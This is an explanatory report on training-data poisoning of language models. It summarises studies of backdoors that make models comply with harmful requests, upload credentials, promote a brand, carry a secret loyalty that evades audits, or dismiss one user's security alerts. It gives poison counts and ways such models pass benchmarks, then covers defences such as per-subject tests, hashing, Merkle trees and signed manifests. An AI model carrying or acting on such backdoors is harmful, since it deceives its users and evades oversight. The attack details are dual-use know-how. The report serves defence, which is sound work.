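The poisoned share of the training data can still be the right measure for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model predicts clean text worse as the poisoned share ε grows, and that the damage approximately follows a power law in ε. It measures the damage as Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε)/P_clean − 1, where P is perplexity. An attacker who wanted to ruin a model's general quality might therefore need far more poison than one who wanted a backdoor.

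### The fine-tuning experiments

Few companies pretrain their own models, so Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an intruder could do. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests whenever the Latin-sounding trigger followed them.

The training data contained three kinds of examples: harmless questions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. The attack's success rate depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

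In one detailed case, 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 gave a success rate of 96%. The model still behaved normally on every request without the trigger, and on 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger. It also got 75% of the questions right on an easy science test, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples and 95% for the original model. A company that chose between the two fine-tuned models on this test alone would have deployed the poisoned one.

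The researchers fitted an equation to the Llama results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

Success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% success in a set of 1,000, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The exact counts are less reliable than the small difference between them. The equation cannot predict a success rate above 86%, although one model reached 96%, and the researchers caution that other equations could fit similar data.

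The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the switch from English to German. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, they ran most settings for the largest dataset only once.

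Training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the model's weights. Raising it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

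The poison worked best when mixed evenly through the dataset, which happens by default when a company shuffles its data before training. When the poison was placed entirely at the beginning, its effect mostly wore off during the clean training that followed. When it was placed at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked well with a constant learning rate but failed when the rate declined towards zero.

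### Teaching a model something harder

Writing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Anthropic limits the main finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and notes that such models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The difference in size matters less for private systems, since many companies run models in the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

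A more recent experiment suggests that harder behaviours take more poisoned examples to teach. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. They also tried to add a backdoor that would make the model issue an additional command, uploading the user's passwords and keys, once the date in its instructions reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

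No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however few clean examples accompanied them. Success became common from about 1,000 of them. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the training data increased, which supports the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the experiment tested dilution over a narrower range than Souly and colleagues did. Its largest clean set was only four times the size of its smallest, compared with a hundredfold difference in their work.

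Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples had almost identical training loss, the usual measure of training progress, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who gets only one training run could not count on success, and a company watching the loss would not see the difference.

The attacker also needed clean examples to keep the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and models with the other backdoors often tried to upload the credentials during ordinary work.

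### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to give bad answers to everyone doesn't need a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ of a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, describes a simulated attack of this kind, in which the researchers put false medical information into The Pile, a popular collection of training text.

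Researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to TechSpot, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. The resulting models gave more harmful answers about both the targeted topics and other medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the amount until false text made up 0.001% of all the training data, and still found an effect.

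Their main measure was how often a poisoned model's answers contained harmful medical content, compared with those of a model trained on the original data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% at the 0.001% level, while TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Both figures could be right if one is an increase and the other a total, but neither source explains how they relate. Either way, the effect is far smaller than that of a backdoor that works nearly every time, though it may be more dangerous in a hospital because any patient's question could produce a harmful answer.

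The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired them.

TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles, costing less than $100 to generate. This estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a constant share of the training data. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents comes from a different situation, in which the attacker uses a made-up trigger that clean text hardly ever contains. The Pile, by contrast, contained more than 14 million references to the 60 medical topics, and many of these would contradict the false claims. The share of poisoned data may therefore matter more when an attacker tries to change what a model says about a familiar subject.

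To catch harmful answers, Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their program identifies the medical terms in an answer and the claimed relationship between them, then flags the claim if that relationship isn't in the graph. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, says the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, of 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

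A company could build something similar for its purchasing assistant by checking each price or contract date in an answer against its supplier database. This works whether the error came from poisoned training data or an altered document, as long as the intruder could not also change the database. It would not catch an assistant that recommends the attacker's supplier without stating anything false.

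### What 250 means for the purchasing assistant

About 250 poisoned examples would make up 1.25% of the purchasing assistant's 20,000 fine-tuning pairs, but the experiments do not support treating 250 as the number an intruder would need.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Same number as a share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 failed | 1.25% |
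| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | 0.25% to 0.45% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Comply with harmful requests | 100 gave 96% success in one case | 0.5% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Upload credentials | None succeeded below 750; common from about 1,000 | 3.75% to 5% |

The count of 250 comes from pretraining documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while a question about bearings and its answer might total 100 tokens. Souly and colleagues also trained on each fine-tuning example only once. Companies often train on a small dataset several times, which would repeat the poisoned examples. A different learning rate can also change the required number more than fourfold, as it did in the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests.

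Above all, none of these experiments taught a model to prefer a supplier. An intruder might not need an unusual trigger for this, since the subject of bearings could serve as one, but the company's existing pairs about bearings would compete with the poisoned ones. Suppose 200 of the existing pairs mention bearings and name several suppliers. If the intruder added 50 pairs favouring one firm, they would make up only about 0.25% of the dataset but a fifth of the pairs about bearings. Rewriting 50 of the existing pairs instead would raise that share to a quarter and remove some of the competition. Experiments that train a model to promote a chosen name are a better guide to how many pairs this would take.

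### Whether later training removes the poison

A company might hope that its next round of fine-tuning will undo the damage. The results so far point in different directions.

| Poisoned model | Further clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, switch to German | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | Fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in |
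| Pythia 6.9B, switch to German | 2,000 examples, including German questions answered in English | Close to zero |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to German | 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comply with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Close to zero |

These results from Souly and colleagues are less encouraging than they look. In the German tests, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained the models on examples that directly opposed it. A company that doesn't know about the bearings bias can't write examples against it. The Llama test didn't require knowing what the backdoor did, but it used 100,000 clean examples, five times as many as the purchasing department has.

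Earlier studies had also disagreed about whether backdoors survive later training. As Souly and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models. That year, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in pretraining to make models output gibberish survived later training, while one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

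The strongest evidence of persistence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They wanted the finished model to download and run an outside program whenever a user's request included a file path containing the word "anthropic". After pretraining, they put each model through three clean stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on preferred answers, and practice at command-line tasks.

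The backdoor survived all three. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, it worked in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure for 32 attempts was 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often, with the largest model's average rising from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% once the model had been trained to follow requests. A company that tested the downloaded model before fine-tuning it could therefore have underestimated the danger.

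The form of the poison made a large difference. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, in the style of manuals or technical notes. Documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations achieved only 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not remove a false belief, because nothing in the clean data corrects it.

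This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poison can survive clean training, but not that a few hundred documents would be enough for this kind of attack.

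The bias is harder to remove because the company retrains the purchasing assistant on its own saved answers and their ratings. If the assistant recommends the intruder's supplier and a buyer rates the answer highly, the company may keep training the bias into the model even after deleting the intruder's original pairs.

A company that finds poisoned training pairs should retrain from the model it originally downloaded, using data it has checked, instead of adding clean examples to the affected version. The new training data should exclude any answers the affected version wrote. Retraining removes what the intruder added during fine-tuning, but not poison that was already in the downloaded model.

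## Fine-tuning data that makes a model favour the attacker

A backdoor that produces gibberish or unexpected German is easy to measure but would be of little use to an attacker. Researchers have also tested fine-tuning data with effects that somebody might pay for, training models to mention a chosen name, recommend a chosen brand or dismiss security alerts about a chosen user. These experiments are closer to the bias an intruder might want in the purchasing assistant. In two of them, ten altered examples had a clear effect.

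### Early experiments with slanted answers

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes a model that does its ordinary task properly but slants its output. For example, a poisoned news summariser might write accurate but flattering summaries whenever an article mentions a certain politician. The paper expresses the attacker's aim as a second test, t*_meta, which gives an output 1 if it serves the attacker and 0 if it does not. The model has to do well on both its ordinary task and this test. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that poisoned models could still achieve good accuracy on their main task.

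The method works only when a question has many acceptable answers. An article may have a dozen good summaries, and the attacker needs the model to choose a flattering one. But an email is either spam or not, so an attacker can change a spam filter's answer only by making it wrong. The purchasing assistant does both kinds of work, since it recommends suppliers and checks whether invoices match their contracts.

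In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make models advertise McDonald's. Their method, AutoPoison, used a language model to rewrite 1% to 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 training examples to mention the brand. Models trained on more of these answers mentioned it more often, while standard measures of text quality barely changed. When the researchers asked one poisoned model for Sweden's most famous companies, it listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Llama 2, the newest model they tested, was more resistant than older models of similar size when 5% or less of the data was altered.

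In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, published the same year, Yan, Yadav and colleagues used poisoned examples to train a model called Alpaca to answer questions about one topic as if the user had also asked for a negative view. With 52 such examples, 0.1% of the training data, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many examples raised it only to 44.5%. When the researchers instead put the request for a negative view in the unpoisoned model's prompt, 11% of its answers were negative. Alpaca followed instructions poorly by today's standards, so the gap between poisoning and prompting would probably be smaller now.

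The poisoned Alpaca answered general questions about as well as before, scoring 5.0 out of 10 instead of 5.1. Its score for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so a test of that topic would have revealed a problem. Yet Yan and colleagues found the bias hard for a human reader to spot without looking things up.

### Ten altered examples in a thousand

These studies are hard to compare because they used different models, topics and measures. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tried to make each model insert chosen content, such as a year or a place, whenever a user asked for one kind of writing, such as a poem. The request itself triggers the insertion, so the user does not have to type a special phrase. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning one that leaves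 the user's question unchanged.

The training data consist of two parts:

D_train = D_clean ∪ D_poison

The clean set, D_clean, contains N instructions from ordinary tasks, T_benign, with good answers. The poison set, D_poison, contains M instructions from the target task, T_target, and every answer includes something from the attacker's list, E*. M is much smaller than N, and T_benign and T_target do not overlap.

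After training, the researchers give the model f new instructions. For an instruction x, the score S(x, f(x); E*) is 1 if the answer contains anything on the attacker's list and 0 if it does not. Two averages of this score describe the attack:

Attack success rate = average of S over instructions from T_target

Spillover rate = average of S over instructions from T_benign

The attacker wants the success rate near 100% and the spillover rate near 0%. A model that mentions Guatemala in 400 of 500 poems has a success rate of 80%. If it also mentions Guatemala in 2 of 500 answers on other tasks, its spillover rate is 0.4%, and few users will notice anything odd outside poetry.

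The clean set had 1,000 examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and most runs added only ten poisoned ones. The attacker's chosen content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. Some runs always used the same item, such as "Guatemala", and others allowed any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. Each poisoned answer mentioned the content either once or five times. These choices gave 16 versions of the attack at the main answer length of 500 words.

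On the poetry task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all the models and versions of the attack. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. An intruder who did not know which version worked best on a given model could do much worse than 70%.

Spillover averaged 0.47%, but two models averaged between 1.3% and 1.4%, and the worst single version reached 6.6%. The figure in the paper's summary, below 0.5%, is therefore true only of the average. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point, and in 16 of the 36 comparisons the poisoned model did slightly better. A company that relied on such tests to approve a new version would have no reason to reject the poisoned model.

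A few of the successes may be coincidences, because poems often mention birds without any poisoning, but coincidence probably does not explain much of the result. When Sun and colleagues trained one of the models with a different setting, seven of the 16 versions had no successes, so chance mentions of the content the attacker wanted cannot be very common.

### What made the attack weaker or stronger

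| Condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One mention in each poisoned answer, same item every time | 26.0% |
| Five mentions, same item every time | 57.7% |
| Answers of 100 words, one mention | 33.7% |
| Answers of 500 words, one mention | 26.0% |
| Answers of 1,000 words, one mention | 11.4% |
| Writing a poem from a title | 38.8% |
| Expanding a summary into a story | 22.0% |
| Writing a story from given facts | 12.3% |

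The attack worked best when the user left the model free to choose what to write. Titles averaged three words, while the lists of facts averaged 56 and left less room for anything else. The attack may therefore work better on an open question such as "Which supplier should we use?" than on a question about a delivery date in a contract. This is a guess, because all the tasks in the main tests were creative writing.

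Longer answers weakened the attack mainly because the content the attacker wanted got lost in them. In a follow-up test with one model, the researchers put the year near the start of each 1,000-word poisoned answer, and the success rate rose from 13.2% to 45.6%. Without this placement, the success rate was lower at 500 words (4.4%) than at 1,000, so the attack does not weaken steadily with length for every model. A recommendation usually names the supplier early, so an assistant's long replies may offer less protection than the average suggests.

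Success also depended on the kind of content. When the target could be any year, five mentions in each poisoned answer produced a success rate of 77.9%. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of which were not in the poison. They had learned to mention years in general instead of memorising a list. With people's names, the same approach succeeded only 12.7% of the time, because the models mostly repeated the few names they had seen. The rate rose to 50.4% when the target was one fixed name, which is the version most like promoting a single supplier.

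It is unclear whether an obscure supplier would be harder to promote than a famous one. Sun and colleagues had more success with words common on the web, but they compared only four words. In the earlier AutoPoison tests, a fictional brand spread more than McDonald's did. Model size made no consistent difference.

The largest difference came from the training method. Most of the runs used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. When the researchers adjusted all the weights of three models instead, the attack's average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that spreading the adjustments across the whole model weakens the poison's effect. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for these runs, and Souly and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack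 needs. It therefore isn't clear from this experiment that training all the weights would protect a company.

Another setting controls whether the model learns to predict only the answers or the questions as well. Including the questions lowered the average attack success rate across three models from 38.6% to 17.7%. The rate fell from 37.1% to 4.4% in one model but only from 33.5% to 26.3% in another.

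The number ten is also a little misleading, because the training program went through the data six times and so trained each model on poisoned examples 60 times. That is similar to the 50 to 90 examples, each used once, that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although ten examples repeated six times are not the same as 60 different ones. Twenty examples usually worked better than ten. In a small test on the hardest task, the success rate for one fixed name rose from 4.8% to 28.6%.

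### What the ten examples had to compete with

In *PoisonForge*, the target task was writing poems, and the clean data contained none. The ten poisoned examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning set but were the only poems in it.

The purchasing assistant's data, by contrast, already contains 200 pairs about bearings. The experiment did not test whether ten added pairs can change a model's answers when existing pairs conflict with them.

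It is a better guide to subjects that the data hardly cover. If the manufacturer had never bought solar panels, ten invented pairs about panels could be the only ones on that subject, and the assistant might repeat their recommendation when someone first asked. A company can look for this weakness by sorting its training pairs by subject and having a buyer read every pair on any subject that has only a handful, which would take a few minutes for ten pairs.

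An intruder with write access can also create such a gap by deleting the 200 genuine pairs about bearings before adding his own. That would remove 1% of the dataset and might not affect the assistant's other answers.

### From mentioning a brand to recommending it

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested something that resembles a commercial attack, in which a phrase such as "fast food" in a question makes the model recommend one brand. An AI agent wrote the poisoned examples, and the researchers varied how many they used.

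| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1% of the data) | 61% | 46% | 31% |
| 50 (5%) | 66% | 74% | 63% |
| 100 (10%) | 89% | 93% | 82% |
| 200 (20%) | 96% | 94% | 95% |

The results with ten examples are broadly similar to those of Sun and colleagues, although the two teams used different tasks and methods. A reliable bias took many more examples than an occasional one, but an intruder may not need reliability. If the purchasing assistant named his supplier in a third of its answers about bearings, he could gain a lot of business, and the variety in the other answers would make the pattern harder to notice.

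In the brand results, older methods with cruder triggers succeeded about as often as attacks written by an agent. These results do not support the *AutoBackdoor* paper's description of the agent's attacks as more effective than handmade ones. The agent did save labour, because an intruder who once had to write 200 plausible conversations about purchasing could now have a model write them.

Standard defences, including further training on clean examples, often left the success rate above 60%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, says nobody yet has an effective way to remove such behaviour from a model in use. This slightly overstates the problem, since Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one backdoor whose behaviour they already knew.

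Some recent work on covert advertising studies models that are instructed to advertise, rather than models with a bias trained into their weights. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests programs that look for hidden promotions in a model's answers. One program missed 119 of 1,904 hidden advertisements in a comparison set, or 6%. When newer models wrote the advertisements using emotional appeals, it missed 549 of 1,904, or 29%. A poisoned assistant's recommendations might be even harder to detect, because an employee who asks for a supplier expects the answer to praise one. Microsoft found companies planting recommendations in assistants' memories, which shows that some businesses already want this kind of influence.

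### Loyalty to one person

Inserting a brand name is simple, but an attacker might prefer a model that serves his interests more generally and adapts what it says to the conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried to train a limited version of this into three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models were meant to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action, such as sabotage, when it would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views in that direction.

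The attack worked in about 70% of suitable test conversations at all three sizes. The models encouraged action in no more than 2.5% of conversations where the user did not meet the condition, and in no more than 1% of those about another politician. This precision depended on counterexamples in the training data, in which the model refused. A model trained without them also encouraged action in 22% of conversations where the user did not meet the condition and 19% of those about another politician.

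Flexible loyalty took far more data than a response to a fixed phrase. The researchers trained one model to praise the same politician whenever the user typed a certain sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The flexible loyalty required the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, roughly 65% of them poisoned. When poisoned examples made up only 3.125% of a much larger set, the success rate was still 55.5%, but the model was trained on about 48,000 of them, more than twice the size of the purchasing assistant's entire fine-tuning set.

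The models trained on diluted data also rarely showed the loyalty when an automated tester improvised its own conversations, doing so in three of 300. Testers who did not know whom the models favoured could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones, but a search of the training data found poisoned examples. An intruder in a small company's systems would therefore find it much easier to train an assistant to associate one supplier's name with one subject than to train it to serve that supplier in every situation.

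### An alert investigator that overlooks one user

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read, and some use a language model to pick out the ones that need attention. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested whether poisoned fine-tuning could make such a model ignore one person. In their scenario, a team that protects critical infrastructure runs the model on its own machines. Alerts that the model classifies as malicious go to more powerful tools for investigation, and about 90% of alerts need no further work. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model because it scores better on a security test.

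The researchers invented 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a short text about a suspicious program and a label. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts about a user called Alice and labelled all of them benign. They added 100 of these to the ordinary alerts for training and kept the other 100 to test the bias.

| Model | Correct on the general test | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
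|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned Llama with the original would see the score rise from 18% to 82.7% and might deploy the poisoned model. That model would look disappointing next to one trained on clean data, but a company that has only the altered dataset cannot make that comparison.

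This kind of bias would help an intruder more directly than a slanted recommendation, which pays only if someone acts on it and money reaches the right firm. An intruder who controls Alice's account benefits as soon as the model dismisses an alert about her, because the alert never reaches the tools that would have examined it. He could then use her account to copy files or install software with less risk of discovery. The researchers imagine that the team downloads a poisoned model, but an intruder could aim for the same result by changing labels in the company's own records of past alerts. He would then need to still have access, or regain it, once the company had trained and deployed a new version.

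### How far the alert experiment can be trusted

The experiment is weaker evidence of a bias towards Alice than the 100% figures suggest. A model that dismissed every alert, whoever it concerned, would correctly handle 85% of the ordinary alerts, because 850 of those 1,000 were benign, and both poisoned models scored slightly lower than that.

Both poisoned models also scored exactly 82.7%, which adds up to 100% with the untuned Qwen's 17.3%. We would expect these scores if the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. The match could be a coincidence, and Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught, which would settle the matter.

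The training data make this explanation more plausible. The 100 false labels were only 9% of the 1,100 alerts, but they were 40% of the malicious ones. A model could easily have learned from them that suspicious programs are usually harmless, without using the name at all. Even without poison, the Qwen model dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts.

A model that dismissed everything would be dangerous, but much less useful to an intruder than one that overlooked only Alice. Analysts who normally receive a few hundred alerts would suddenly receive none, and someone would investigate. If the model overlooked only Alice, the rest of the analysts' work would be unchanged.

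Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were synthetic and all had the same structure, whereas real security logs vary widely. They also tested only one biased name and two small models. Their results are good evidence that a model can get a high score and still fail completely on the alerts that matter most. Further tests are needed to show whether 100 false labels can teach a model to protect one user while it continues to catch everyone else.

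### Why the average hides the bias

An overall score combines results from many kinds of question, and each kind counts in proportion to its share of the test. If group g has n_g of the N questions and the model answers a fraction a_g of them correctly, the overall accuracy is

A = Σ (n_g / N) × a_g

Only five of the 500 questions in the purchasing assistant's test are about bearings, so wrong answers to them can lower its score by at most one percentage point. Ordinary improvement on the other questions can easily raise the score by more than that, as in these invented results.

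| Questions about (invented results) | Number | Correct, old version | Correct, poisoned new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and contract terms | 250 | 215 (86%) | 225 (90%) |
| Invoices | 140 | 119 (85%) | 126 (90%) |
| Suppliers of other goods | 105 | 84 (80%) | 89 (85%) |
| Suppliers of bearings | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All questions | 500 | 422 (84.4%) | 440 (88.0%) |

The new version answers 22 more questions correctly on the first three subjects and four fewer on bearings, which raises its overall score by 3.6 points. This can happen because most of the fine-tuning data are genuine and still teach the assistant useful things. A manager who sees only the overall score would approve the new version, because it does worse on only 1% of the questions in the test.

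Reporting results for each subject separately reveals the failure, but five questions are too few to judge a subject reliably. Suppose the company tests 200 subjects with five questions each, and the assistant's true accuracy is 80% on every subject. By chance alone, it will get two or fewer right on about 12 subjects, and staff would have to investigate them all. With 20 questions per subject, the chance of getting eight or fewer right, which is an equally low score, falls to about one in 10,000 for each subject. That takes 4,000 questions, so the company might start with the subjects on which it spends the most.

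Even this fails when the test accepts several answers. If three approved firms sell bearings, including the intruder's, and the test counts any of them as correct, an assistant that always names the intruder's firm scores 100%. The company would have to count how often the assistant names each firm. If the old version named one supplier in 15 of 50 differently worded questions about bearings and the new version named it in 46, the assistant's recommendations have changed. The cause could still be innocent, such as a new contract with better prices, and the company would have to look at the training pairs to find out.

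For alerts, the team can make a more direct comparison by taking one malicious alert, changing only the user's name and seeing whether the model's decision changes. Lamerton and Roger used a similar check when they replaced their politician with four others. Running the alert under the names of all 2,000 employees would take 2,000 short queries and would expose a model that flagged it for everyone except Alice. It would also have shown whether the poisoned models in the alert experiment favoured Alice or dismissed every alert. The check would miss a bias that depends on something else, such as a particular program or computer, unless the team varied those details as well.

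## Signed records and proofs of training data

Tests of a model's answers reveal a bias only on subjects that somebody thinks to test. A company can also compare its data with records of the version it approved, which shows whether anyone has changed the data without requiring a guess about what an intruder wanted. This comparison is exact and takes little computation, but it works only if the company made the right records before the intrusion and kept them where the intruder could not change them.

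### From one hash to a signed list

If the purchasing assistant's 20,000 question-and-answer pairs share a single hash, changing one price changes the hash but doesn't show which pair was altered. The company can find the altered pair if it records a hash for each one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, so 20,000 hashes take up only 640,000 bytes. The pairs have to stay in a fixed format, because an extra space changes a hash just as a forged price does.

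A Merkle tree condenses the list into one value. The company's software joins the first two hashes, h_1 and h_2, and computes a hash of the result:

h_12 = H(h_1 ∘ h_2)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means putting one value after the other. The software does the same with the third and fourth hashes, and so on, which reduces 20,000 hashes to 10,000. The next round leaves 5,000, and after 15 rounds one hash remains, the root. If anyone edits, adds or deletes a pair, the root changes.

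To show that a pair belongs to the approved set, someone must provide the pair, its position and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The checker combines these from the bottom up and compares the result with the root. For n records, a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ neighbouring hashes. A proof for one of 20,000 records therefore needs at most 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes.

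The company gains little from the tree when it checks its whole dataset, because a computer can compare all 20,000 hashes in a moment. The tree is more useful when a program checks a few records at a time, or when an outside auditor should see one record but not the rest. The auditor could still guess at a short neighbouring record, such as a price, by hashing each guess and comparing the result with the record's hash. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

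An intruder who can alter a training pair can often alter the list of hashes too, so the company signs the list, called a manifest, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the manifest has not changed since it was signed. The company then adds each new manifest to an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not edit or remove them. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

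An intruder with full control of the log could still alter an entry and rewrite every later one to match. The company therefore needs to keep the log under accounts that the AI system's administrators cannot use, or send the newest hash to an outside auditor every day.

### What the NSA, CISA and their partners recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends many of the same measures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published version 1.0 on 22 May 2025 jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

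The agencies advise organisations to sign the original version of a dataset and have each person who revises it sign the revision. They recommend signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers. A signed, append-only ledger should record every change, and an updated item should become a new entry with a note of what changed. The agencies accept that an organisation may sometimes need to delete old material.

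Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database for changes. The NSA also advises organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as training data. For the purchasing assistant, this feedback would include saved conversations and staff ratings.

Hashes also protect against a known weakness of public datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the material. When a website's registration expires, anyone can buy the address and replace what it hosts. According to the guidance, buying enough addresses to poison one such dataset can cost as little as $60. If the publisher includes a hash of each original item, anyone downloading the dataset can reject the replacements.

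Other parts of the advice fit the experiments less well. The agencies suggest adding clean training data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Results that Souly and colleagues published later that year suggest this may help much less than the guidance implies. The agencies also say that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but ten added pairs about solar panels might cause no visible change until someone asked about that topic.

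### Signing a model together with its data

A model usually consists of several files, and an intruder needs to change only one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bundle can include the weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature file lists every file with its hash, has room for notes, and contains a signature that covers the whole list. It is stored alongside the model, so a company doesn't have to repackage the model's files.

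Signers can use a key they already have, or a certificate from their own company or an outside authority. They can also use Sigstore, which ties a signature to a login such as a work email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes short-lived certificates, which leave no long-term key to steal, and a public log that can help expose a signature made by a rogue insider. The log helps only if somebody checks it for unexpected signatures. A company that doesn't want outsiders to see when it approves data can run a private version of Sigstore.

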